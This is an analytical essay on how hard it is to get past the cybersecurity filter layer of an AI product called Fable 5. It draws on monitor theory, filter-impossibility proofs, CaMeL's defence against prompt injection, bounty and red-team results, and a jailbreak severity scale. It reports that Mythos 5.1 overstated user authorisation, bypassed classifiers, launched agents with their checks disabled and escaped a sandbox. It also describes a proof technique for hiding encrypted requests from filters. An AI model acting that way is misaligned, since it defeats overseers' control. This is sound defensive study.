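Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Flaws in a protection mechanism rarely appear in normal use, so people have to find them by inspection, and they can inspect only what they understand. Anderson wanted a small monitor for this reason, and Fable's classifier falls short in the same way. Many conventional systems also miss the standard. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, concluded that least privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to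 thrive". However, most ordinary software at least has an exact specification that a tester can compare it with.

Under least privilege, each user and program gets only the access needed for the job. Anthropic follows this principle when it lifts the biology filters for a vetted biologist but leaves the cybersecurity filters in place. It doesn't do so in the public product, where even a request for a dinner recipe goes to a model with all the hacking ability of Mythos. The layer substitutes a weaker model only after it has recognised a request as risky. A stricter design would give the public a model that lacked the dangerous skills, if a developer could remove them without making it worse at ordinary programming. A safeguard layer around unchanged weights adds security afterwards, and Anderson warned in 1972 that there is little chance of doing this unless designers build security in from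 the start.

### Open design and the hidden safeguards

Under the principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on something small and replaceable, such as a password, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Outsiders can then examine the design without weakening the mechanism, and a sceptical user can judge whether it is good enough.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 tested this principle. The original system card of 9 June described a safeguard against people using Fable to build rival frontier models, for example by designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. Fable's other filters hand flagged requests to another model, but this safeguard would have kept Fable answering and made it less effective without telling the user. The passage, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, listed three methods, which were rewriting the prompt, steering the model's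 internal activity, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many AI researchers were angry too, and in response Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model. The changelog in its revised card records that the change had been made by 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, users now see which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

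Anthropic had announced the safeguard and named its methods, but it hid whether the safeguard had acted on a particular answer. Hiding this has some value as a defence, because an attacker who sees a block knows that the wording failed and can try another. But it also meant that users could not detect a false positive. A researcher whose harmless question triggered the safeguard would have received a poor answer and might have relied on it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have measured how often this happened, and complaints from users, the usual check on an overcautious filter, would have stopped working.

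Two of the methods would also have made it harder to distinguish a safeguard layer from a different model. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it answers, and fine-tuning changes its weights, so for the affected requests Fable would no longer have been Mythos with filters around it. The visible fallback does not change the weights.

The layer's design is now fairly open. Anthropic has published its cybersecurity tiers, its two-stage method and how it trains the classifiers, but not the classifiers themselves, so the layer still depends partly on a secret. Saltzer and Schroeder would accept secrecy about a password, which is small and which its owner can replace in a minute. A classifier is larger and harder to replace, and an attacker who had a copy could try millions of wordings on it without leaving a trace in Anthropic's logs.

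### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a flawless monitor can enforce only certain kinds of policy. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones, for any mechanism that watches a system run and stops it before it breaks a rule. The policy has to meet three conditions:

- Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone, and not on what happens in other runs.
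- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens at any point in an acceptable run (Basin et al., 2012). One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce it, the monitor records only whether the program has read a file, and blocks any later attempt to send. Access control policies are also safety properties.

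A reference monitor can't enforce a rule against leaking information. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been different, and a monitor watching one run can't see the other possible runs. It also can't enforce a promise that no user will wait forever, because any wait might still end. It can enforce a maximum waiting time if the designer sets one.

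Applied to Fable, the result implies that a rule such as "Never output working ransomware" has the right form for a monitor to enforce. The violation happens at a definite point in one answer and can't be undone once the user has read it, but the system can cut the answer off first. "Never give an attacker an ability that they did not already have" lacks this form because it depends on what the person knows, what other tools offer and what the same person has obtained in other conversations. This second rule is much closer to what Anthropic wants, since its case for release depends on how much a leak adds to what attackers can already do.

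Schneider's analysis also suggests a compromise, in which a monitor enforces a stricter rule that implies the desired one but also stops some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, it blocks every run and is perfectly safe. Fable's safety margin is such a compromise. Several monitors on the same system together enforce all of their rules, so Anthropic can add a biology filter without weakening the one for cybersecurity.

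The result assumes that the monitor has information only about what has happened so far in the run. It does not cover methods that analyse or alter a program beforehand, and training a model to refuse is more like those methods. Schneider sees little difference between stopping the run and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as Fable's fallback does. In either case, the monitor needs a reliable way to recognise the forbidden step. A file system has one, but identifying "working ransomware" requires a judgement about what a piece of text means.

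### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can make such judgements reliably in every case. They start from Rice's theorem (1953). For any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour.

A filter that must judge code by its behaviour, whether in a request or in an answer, cannot judge every program correctly. For example, if a program carries out a long calculation and deletes the user's files once it finishes, the filter has to decide whether the calculation will ever finish to know whether the program is destructive. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for all programs.

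The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines and texts of limited length. It also concerns a filter that must classify every program correctly, whereas a real filter can get most programs right and block any it cannot classify. Antivirus software has the same limit and, though imperfect, has been useful for decades.

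A second argument in the paper does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that sees only the model's answers, permitting some texts and forbidding others. Any forbidden text can be encoded as a permitted one. If the model can do the encoding and the user can reverse it, the permitted text delivers the forbidden content. The filter cannot detect which codes the user knows, so it can guarantee blocking that content only by forbidding the permitted text too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a filter that offers this guarantee must forbid either everything or nothing.

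This proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, but Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes even in arithmetic. This assumption has become more realistic, because today's models are much better at following such instructions, particularly when they can run programs. The proof also assumes that the user might know any conceivable code. But a code that turns one particular forbidden text into one particular innocent text is of little use to someone who hasn't seen the forbidden text, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a more general method.

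Most importantly for Fable, the filter in the proof examines only the answer. The researchers say that their strict result does not apply to systems that consider the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also exclude methods that read a model's internal activity, as the probe does, although they doubt that anyone could guarantee that such methods are reliable. The strongest result in the paper therefore does not apply to Fable's layer. The weaker point about programs still does, and users could still assemble something harmful from permitted answers.

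Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that would meet Anderson's standard. The developer would approve a fixed set of requests and answers in advance and allow nothing else. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and the developer would still have to check what users could build by combining entries.

### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Filters normally have less because one as large as the model would double the cost and would itself need guarding.

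Their main proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle they use starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Suppose *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver who does not know the factors of 33 has to square ten times in a row, and ends with 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer or to speed up the squaring by using more machines.

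In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that generates text by choosing each word at random from the possible next words, and uses them in place of the program's random numbers. The model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and carries out the request. The filter has much less time, too little to distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

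Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters, in exchange for further assumptions.

| What the filter checks | How powerful the filter may be | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any efficient program | The attacker and the model share a secret key, and one-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any efficient program | The model holds a private key that matches a public one, and public-key encryption exists |
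| Prompts and answers | Any efficient program, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm is of a kind that no efficient filter can recognise |

Most cryptographers accept the proofs' assumptions about encryption. But the proofs are a limited guide to Fable, because each shows only that some model exists which no such filter can guard. The researchers concede that the model they construct for their main result behaves in a contrived way. An ordinary language model does not search its prompts for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds inside. Anthropic itself trained Fable, so Fable would do this only if someone had planted the behaviour or training had produced it by accident.

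The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. People had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity before an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to treat the result as a warning, but the result still doesn't measure Fable.

The main proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while the model is running. Fable's classifier roughly meets this assumption, but the probe does not. It reads the model's activations after the model has done the heavy computation, and so avoids much of the disadvantage of being small. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety and that judgement has to be part of the system that does the thinking. Their argument gives some support to Anthropic's decision to read the model's internal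 activity, but it does not show that a probe that computes a simple weighted sum can read that activity well enough.

Under their assumptions, these results rule out a guarantee, but not a filter that stops most attackers most of the time. The layer therefore has to be judged by how much effort it takes to defeat, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the work factor. It is easy to calculate for a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. They warn that most protection mechanisms allow no such calculation, because an attacker gets in by finding a mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. A jailbreak is such a mistake, so the effort needed to defeat a filter can't be reliably estimated either.

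Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss systems that record a breach instead of preventing it, but they doubted these because an intruder who gets into a computer can often erase the evidence. Anthropic's logs are safer from this because they are on servers that a jailbreak does not reach. But a log helps only if someone recognises the harmful exchange in it, and the attacker has already made that exchange look harmless to one classifier.

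### Monitors for an agent's tools

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and controlling what a model can access as well as what it can write. This works best when the model acts as an agent that sends emails, opens files or makes payments. A monitor can check these actions without interpreting a conversation, because each action has specific parameters, such as a file name or a recipient's address.

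CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. It divides the work between two language models, as Tallam and Miller (2025) describe in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, but never sees untrusted material. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns only data in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the plan, labels each piece of data with its source and who may have it, and checks a written policy before every use of a tool.

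Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF and email the summary to a colleague, and the PDF contains a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it cannot send email, and the plan already specifies the recipient. If the outside address did reach the email tool, its label would show that it came from an untrusted document, and the policy would block the message. The check does not read the hidden text, so it works however persuasive that text is.

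This is close to Anderson's idea. The monitor checks every use of a tool, an attacker's text cannot change the monitor, and its policies are short programs that a person can read. The labels are also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a system that automatically gave each new file the highest secrecy level of any data used to make it.

CaMeL's protection has drawbacks. According to Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up and propose their own improvements, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. They attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally dangerous. Running two models also takes longer, and a large company would have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools. Some information can still leak indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes or how many times the program repeats it.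 Nobody had yet proved that the software enforcing the policies was correct, so by Anderson's standard CaMeL's design might be verifiable but had not yet been verified.

An agent's monitor also has to withstand the agent. If the agent can switch off a permission check, the check is not tamperproof, however exact its rules are. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the company says the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

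CaMeL assumes that the user is honest and that the danger comes from other people's text. It therefore does not solve the problem that Fable's filters address, in which the user may be the attacker. If a criminal asks for an exploit and copies it from the screen, the model uses no tools, so a permission monitor has nothing to check. If the agent's tools run on the criminal's own computer, the criminal can remove the monitor.

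Permission checks would be more useful for vetted security testers. Anthropic or a cloud provider could run the agent on its own servers and let it connect only to systems the client had agreed to have tested. The monitor would check each network address against the agreed list, without having to assess whether the tester's account of the job was true. Someone would still have to confirm that the client owned those systems, and the tester could still copy whatever the agent wrote.

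## How hard the layer is to get past

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected the cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts. It also said it would update the classifiers quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. Several days is a modest standard, since an organised criminal group could pay for that much expert work and a state could pay for years of it.

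People who don't disguise what they want rarely get far. Anthropic checked Fable 5's filters on ExploitBench, a test in which a model writes exploits for 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, though nobody was trying to fool them as a criminal would. Flagging a run took 27 turns on average, in runs of up to 300, so on a long task the full model may do some early work before the fallback takes over.

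### Tests before the June launch

For tests with a real opponent, Anthropic wrote attack tasks such as exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that two of its older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the cause was probably the safeguards and not a lack of skill in the model. The tasks can show whether an attacker gets past the filters, but they are little help in measuring how much harm that attacker could then do with abilities only the newer model has.

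A jailbreak that completed only one of these tasks counted as task-specific. Many of the testers attacked Opus 4.8 behind a close copy of Fable's safeguards, rather than Fable itself. In the public bounty, the copy used the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data, but the probe read Opus 4.8's activations instead of Fable's.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
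| Public bounty, run by Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with the copied safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty, same organisers | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
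| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, about five more on a published automated attack | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable's classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
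| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

Another company, ALICE, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the tasks. Anthropic rewarded the bounty hunters and hired the companies. The UK institute's result is the most independent in the table because the institute is a government body that chose its own tests.

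The institute's findings are also the least comfortable for Anthropic. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, and were still modifying the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to rank Fable's safeguards against others, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Testers would not have to repeat most of that adaptation in a second attempt.

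The unnamed partner sent the same kind of single request to the same version of the safeguards and scored 0%. It used jailbreaks that were already public, whereas the institute developed one against that specific system. The partner's result is good evidence that Anthropic had covered the attacks people knew about in June, but poor evidence of how well the safeguards resist an attacker who keeps adjusting.

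An outside study published a week after the launch found a similar pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the Italian research institute AI4I, to test both models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure. The ten categories go beyond the subjects that Fable's special filters cover, so some of these attacks may have got past only the model's trained refusals, not the filters.

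Earlier defences have done badly once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

Trajectory Labs produced the most serious completed attack in the June tests. It had developed a jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work against the launch version. The company then used the jailbreak to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Its jailbreaks for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks. It also tried a published automated attack, which produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agent tasks.

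Trajectory Labs and the UK institute both found single answers easier to get than completed attacks. This fits how Anthropic trained the classifiers, with extra weight on long agent tasks. That priority makes sense if the main fear is that an unskilled person will hand a whole attack to the model, but a skilled attacker who is stuck on one step may need only a single answer.

Anthropic's automated attacker gives the best comparison between models, because it was used against each of them. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals, and after a block it could return to an earlier point in the conversation, which the bounty hunters could not do. It completed 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their standard safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were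 simple and had legitimate uses. The fall from 57% to 5% is strong evidence that Fable's layer is much harder to get past than its predecessors' safeguards. It doesn't show how well the layer would work against a more capable attacker than Opus 4.7, and attackers' tools are improving too.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic rebuilt this automated test. The attacker now works in a sealed environment with a goal that software can check, and may call Fable up to 400 times per task. The tasks include ransomware, large-scale data theft, the exploitation of real published flaws, remote control of compromised machines and self-replicating programs. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the grader and ran the test eight times on each model. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 on the new version. The earlier 5% came from a different set of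 tasks, so the two rounds do not show a trend.

Filters that are equally hard to get past can still leave different levels of risk. The model behind the 5.1 filters writes working exploits more often than its predecessor, so an attacker who gets past them gains more.

10a Labs tested again with more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts. It could not produce anything an attacker could turn into a weapon, and reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". Trajectory Labs did not find a universal jailbreak either, although it reached some exploits using a second, weaker model.

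Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker called Shade, trained on many red-teaming strategies, including some from Gray Swan's public contests. Gray Swan wrote the tasks itself, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to them. In 24 scenarios, Shade gave Fable a file of code with a known vulnerability. Fable identified vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote an input that demonstrated one, both of which Anthropic now permits, but it never wrote a working exploit. Shade also tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions, without success, and to 100 questions with both good and bad uses, where it succeeded on two.

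Shade failed on all 100 questions. If it could get useful answers to 3% of such harmful questions, the probability of this happening would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that Shade's true success rate on similar questions is below about 3%. This estimate applies to questions like Gray Swan's and an attacker like Shade, and a person with a different approach might do better on the same questions.

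No tester in this round was as independent as the UK institute. Anthropic had contracted 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, and Gray Swan also runs Anthropic's bounty. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit the new model to the institute before release, although it gave similar American organisations access. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The September results look cleaner than June's, but part of the difference could come from the choice of testers, since the September round lacked the one that had made the fastest progress against Fable 5.

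The system card for the November pair mentions the institute again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the institute's testing as part of the alignment assessment, which examines how the model behaves of its own accord, not whether the filters stop a determined user. Fable 5.1's robustness results cannot settle that second question for 5.2 either, because a new model needs a newly trained probe, which may miss different things.

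### The UK institute's measurements of other models

The UK institute has tested safeguards from several developers and found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It also found that jailbreaks were becoming harder to find for some models and some kinds of request. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

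Those figures support both sides of the argument about wide release. Developers who invest in safeguards can quickly make an attack harder, but the institute still got through in seven hours. The Fable result is not directly comparable, because the earlier tests covered biological questions and the June test covered hacking. The institute also said that the June times do not allow comparison. The June test shows only that its experts made partial progress against Fable within hours and had not finished after more than two days. That is consistent with Anthropic's expectation of several days and gives no reason to expect several months.

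Expert time is also only one part of the effort an attack requires. In February 2026 Davies and colleagues at the institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. An automated attack can take very few expert hours but a great many queries. This one set off many blocks before it succeeded, and the researchers concluded that developers need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one. A company that counts only expert hours could think its safeguards had become easier to defeat and miss that an attacker would now find it much harder to stay unnoticed.

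Trajectory Labs tried this automated attack, which had beaten an older design, on Fable's newer safeguards for about five days without finding a universal jailbreak. A team that knew the attack better, or had more time, might have got further.

### What 1,000 hours without a discovery can support

The public bounty supplies the figure most favourable to Anthropic, about 1,000 hours of work without a universal jailbreak. Simple statistics can turn it into an estimate, if one assumes that discoveries arrive at random but at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then:

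P(no discovery) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

With T = 1,000, the upper bound is 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours, or one per 333 hours. If the true rate were higher, a search of this length would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding nothing. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the size of the search.

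The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be zero, with no universal jailbreak to find, or it could be one per 1,443 hours, in which case the bounty would have had a 50% chance of finding none. The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below it. That probability depends on what one believed before the test, and the history of other safeguards gives good reason to believe that a universal jailbreak exists.

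Even so, a universal jailbreak that ordinary enthusiasts could find in an evening would almost certainly have turned up. If people like the bounty hunters needed an average of 100 hours to find one, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. This supports the premise that attackers cannot easily get past the layer.

The bounty result is much less reassuring about attacks that take a lot of work to find. At the upper bound of one discovery per 333 hours, finding one would take a person about eight weeks of full-time work, or a group of 20 a long weekend. To lower that bound to one per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work for 30,000 hours without finding anything, 30 times the effort in the bounty.

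Anthropic estimated the figure of 1,000 hours from the 100,000 attempts, assuming one attempt every 36 seconds on average. Many of these must have been quick variations on a previous try, and an hour of those is worth less than an hour of careful work on a new idea.

The number of discoveries also depends on who counts them. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a public claim to have jailbroken the model with prompts. A bounty has agreed tasks and a referee, so its count of zero is clearer than any count of jailbreaks found elsewhere. By September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity on its own scale for either Fable 5 or 5.1, which is a narrower claim than saying nobody had found any jailbreak.

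### Why real attackers differ from the bounty hunters

The June results suggest that some hours of attack are much more productive than others, which a constant rate doesn't capture. The bounty produced two task-specific jailbreaks in roughly 1,000 hours, or one per 500 hours, and both were for simpler tasks. Trajectory Labs adapted its Firefox jailbreak in five days, which is far less than 500 hours of work unless about a dozen people worked on it full-time. Trajectory Labs had a head start from the earlier version and its testing conditions may have been better, but skill probably explains much of the difference.

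The bound on universal jailbreaks is also weaker for skilled attackers. Suppose experts as good as the UK institute's contributed 50 of the bounty's 1,000 hours. For them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 discoveries per 50 hours, or about one every 17 hours. The other 950 hours would provide almost no evidence about what such experts could do. Anthropic has not published how the hours divide between strong and weak participants, so the bound for the strongest attackers could be closer to one discovery every 17 hours than to one every 333.

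The number of attackers matters as well. If it took 10,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a single attacker would have little hope of finding one. But if 1,000 people each spent ten hours a week looking, one of them would succeed about once a week, and the others could use the jailbreak if the finder shared or sold it. The danger to a public product therefore depends on how soon the first attacker succeeds, even if the typical attacker's chances remain poor. Attackers can also keep searching after the bounty closes, because Fable stays on sale.

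The constant-rate assumption also ignores learning. It implies that someone who has failed for 1,000 hours is no closer to success than a beginner, even though attackers learn something about what the filters recognise each time they are blocked. In Anthropic's week-long public challenge of February 2025, all four successes came in the last two days. If each success had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150. Late successes were to be expected because participants had to work through a series of questions, but most real attacks also take several steps.

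Anthropic's bounty limited this kind of learning. Participants had no access to the API, the interface through which software can send requests directly, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and continue from there. Anthropic listed both limits as reasons for caution. A paying customer with API access faces neither limit. The bounty was easier in some other ways, since participants could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models for help, provided that the tested model did the main intellectual work.

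Bounty hunters also give up when they don't expect to win a prize, since they could spend the time on another company's product. The private bounty on Fable 5 was so difficult that Anthropic turned it into hourly paid work to keep participants engaged. A criminal with a particular victim might persist for longer, and wouldn't need a universal jailbreak if one task was enough. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may also keep it secret, in which case it won't appear in the bounty's results.

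Some of these differences work against the attacker. A tester can trigger thousands of blocks without fear of punishment, but a criminal who does the same from one account is easy for Anthropic's monitoring to detect. Opening new accounts takes time and may require new payment details. Many criminals will choose a less capable model with weaker safeguards long before spending 333 hours on Fable. The bounty measures how hard it is for authorised testers to find a jailbreak, but the harm from real attackers depends just as much on how many think Fable is worth the effort.

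### How updates change the count

Anthropic's updates also break the assumption of a constant rate, because they change the system under attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in more than 99% of cases, the cybersecurity classifier Anthropic retrained in June blocked the technique that had led to the export controls. An update like this can suddenly make a known jailbreak nearly useless, which an attacker's past success rate would not predict.

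Updating the safeguards may do little about jailbreaks that Anthropic doesn't know about. Before the launch, Trajectory Labs had a Firefox jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards. The newer version broke it, but Trajectory Labs restored it with five days of work, so the update slowed the attacker without removing the underlying weakness. Attackers will be locked out most of the time if Anthropic makes each repair faster than they can adapt, but they will have access for most of the time between updates if they adapt faster.

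Retraining can also open new gaps, so Anthropic can't simply add up the hours from successive versions. Bounty participants spent their 1,000 hours on the safeguards as they stood before 5 June, and by 1 July Fable had a different classifier. To reach an upper bound of one discovery per 10,000 hours, Anthropic would need to run 30 bounties of the same size before the next update, all without a success.

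## Which bypasses matter, and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Two jailbreaks can take the same effort to find and differ enormously in the harm they allow. One might get Fable to list the services on a public server, which Anthropic would be willing to permit anyway. Another might get it to write exploits for any target the user names. After a report of one jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three kinds:

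- A *minor* jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Fable blocks as a precaution, or sometimes slightly beyond it.
- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the filters exist to block.
- A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because an attacker can use each one for only a single task, though that task could be producing a working exploit.

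Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were all minor. That is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's pre-launch finding that Fable sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing to rate jailbreaks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings of no real severity, through low, medium and high, to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

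| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It adds nothing | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
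| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | It is already public, or nearly so |

Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the weakness will take a long time to repair, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. Without this rule, a narrow and unreliable technique that had produced one terrible result would be rated low.

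Capability gain can override the other three criteria. If it is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Suppose someone posts a prompt online that makes Fable write a working exploit for a flaw in an old photo-gallery program. For years, a free hacking toolkit has included an exploit for the same flaw. The prompt works the first time and anyone can copy it, so it would score highly on ease and discoverability. But it gives attackers nothing that the toolkit didn't, so its capability gain is zero and it rates CJS-0.

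A month later, someone finds that the same prompt also works on dozens of flaws that no available tool can exploit. Capability gain and breadth are now high as well, so the jailbreak presumably belongs at or near CJS-4. The prompt and the model have not changed, but the rating depends on what people know the jailbreak can do, and the first assessor had no evidence about harder flaws.

A rating can also fall as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

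The scale gives developers and governments a common vocabulary, which they lacked in June, but it doesn't make the assessor independent. If Anthropic scores jailbreaks of its own product, the capability-gain score, which matters most, depends on which rival tools it chooses for comparison. Its September statement that it knew of no "critical" jailbreak covers only the top level, so it may have known of a "high" one.

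### From the launch to the shutdown

The US government was already uneasy about Mythos when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation, a telecoms firm, without needing to be threatened. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

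Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week. They found a way past its cybersecurity filters and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

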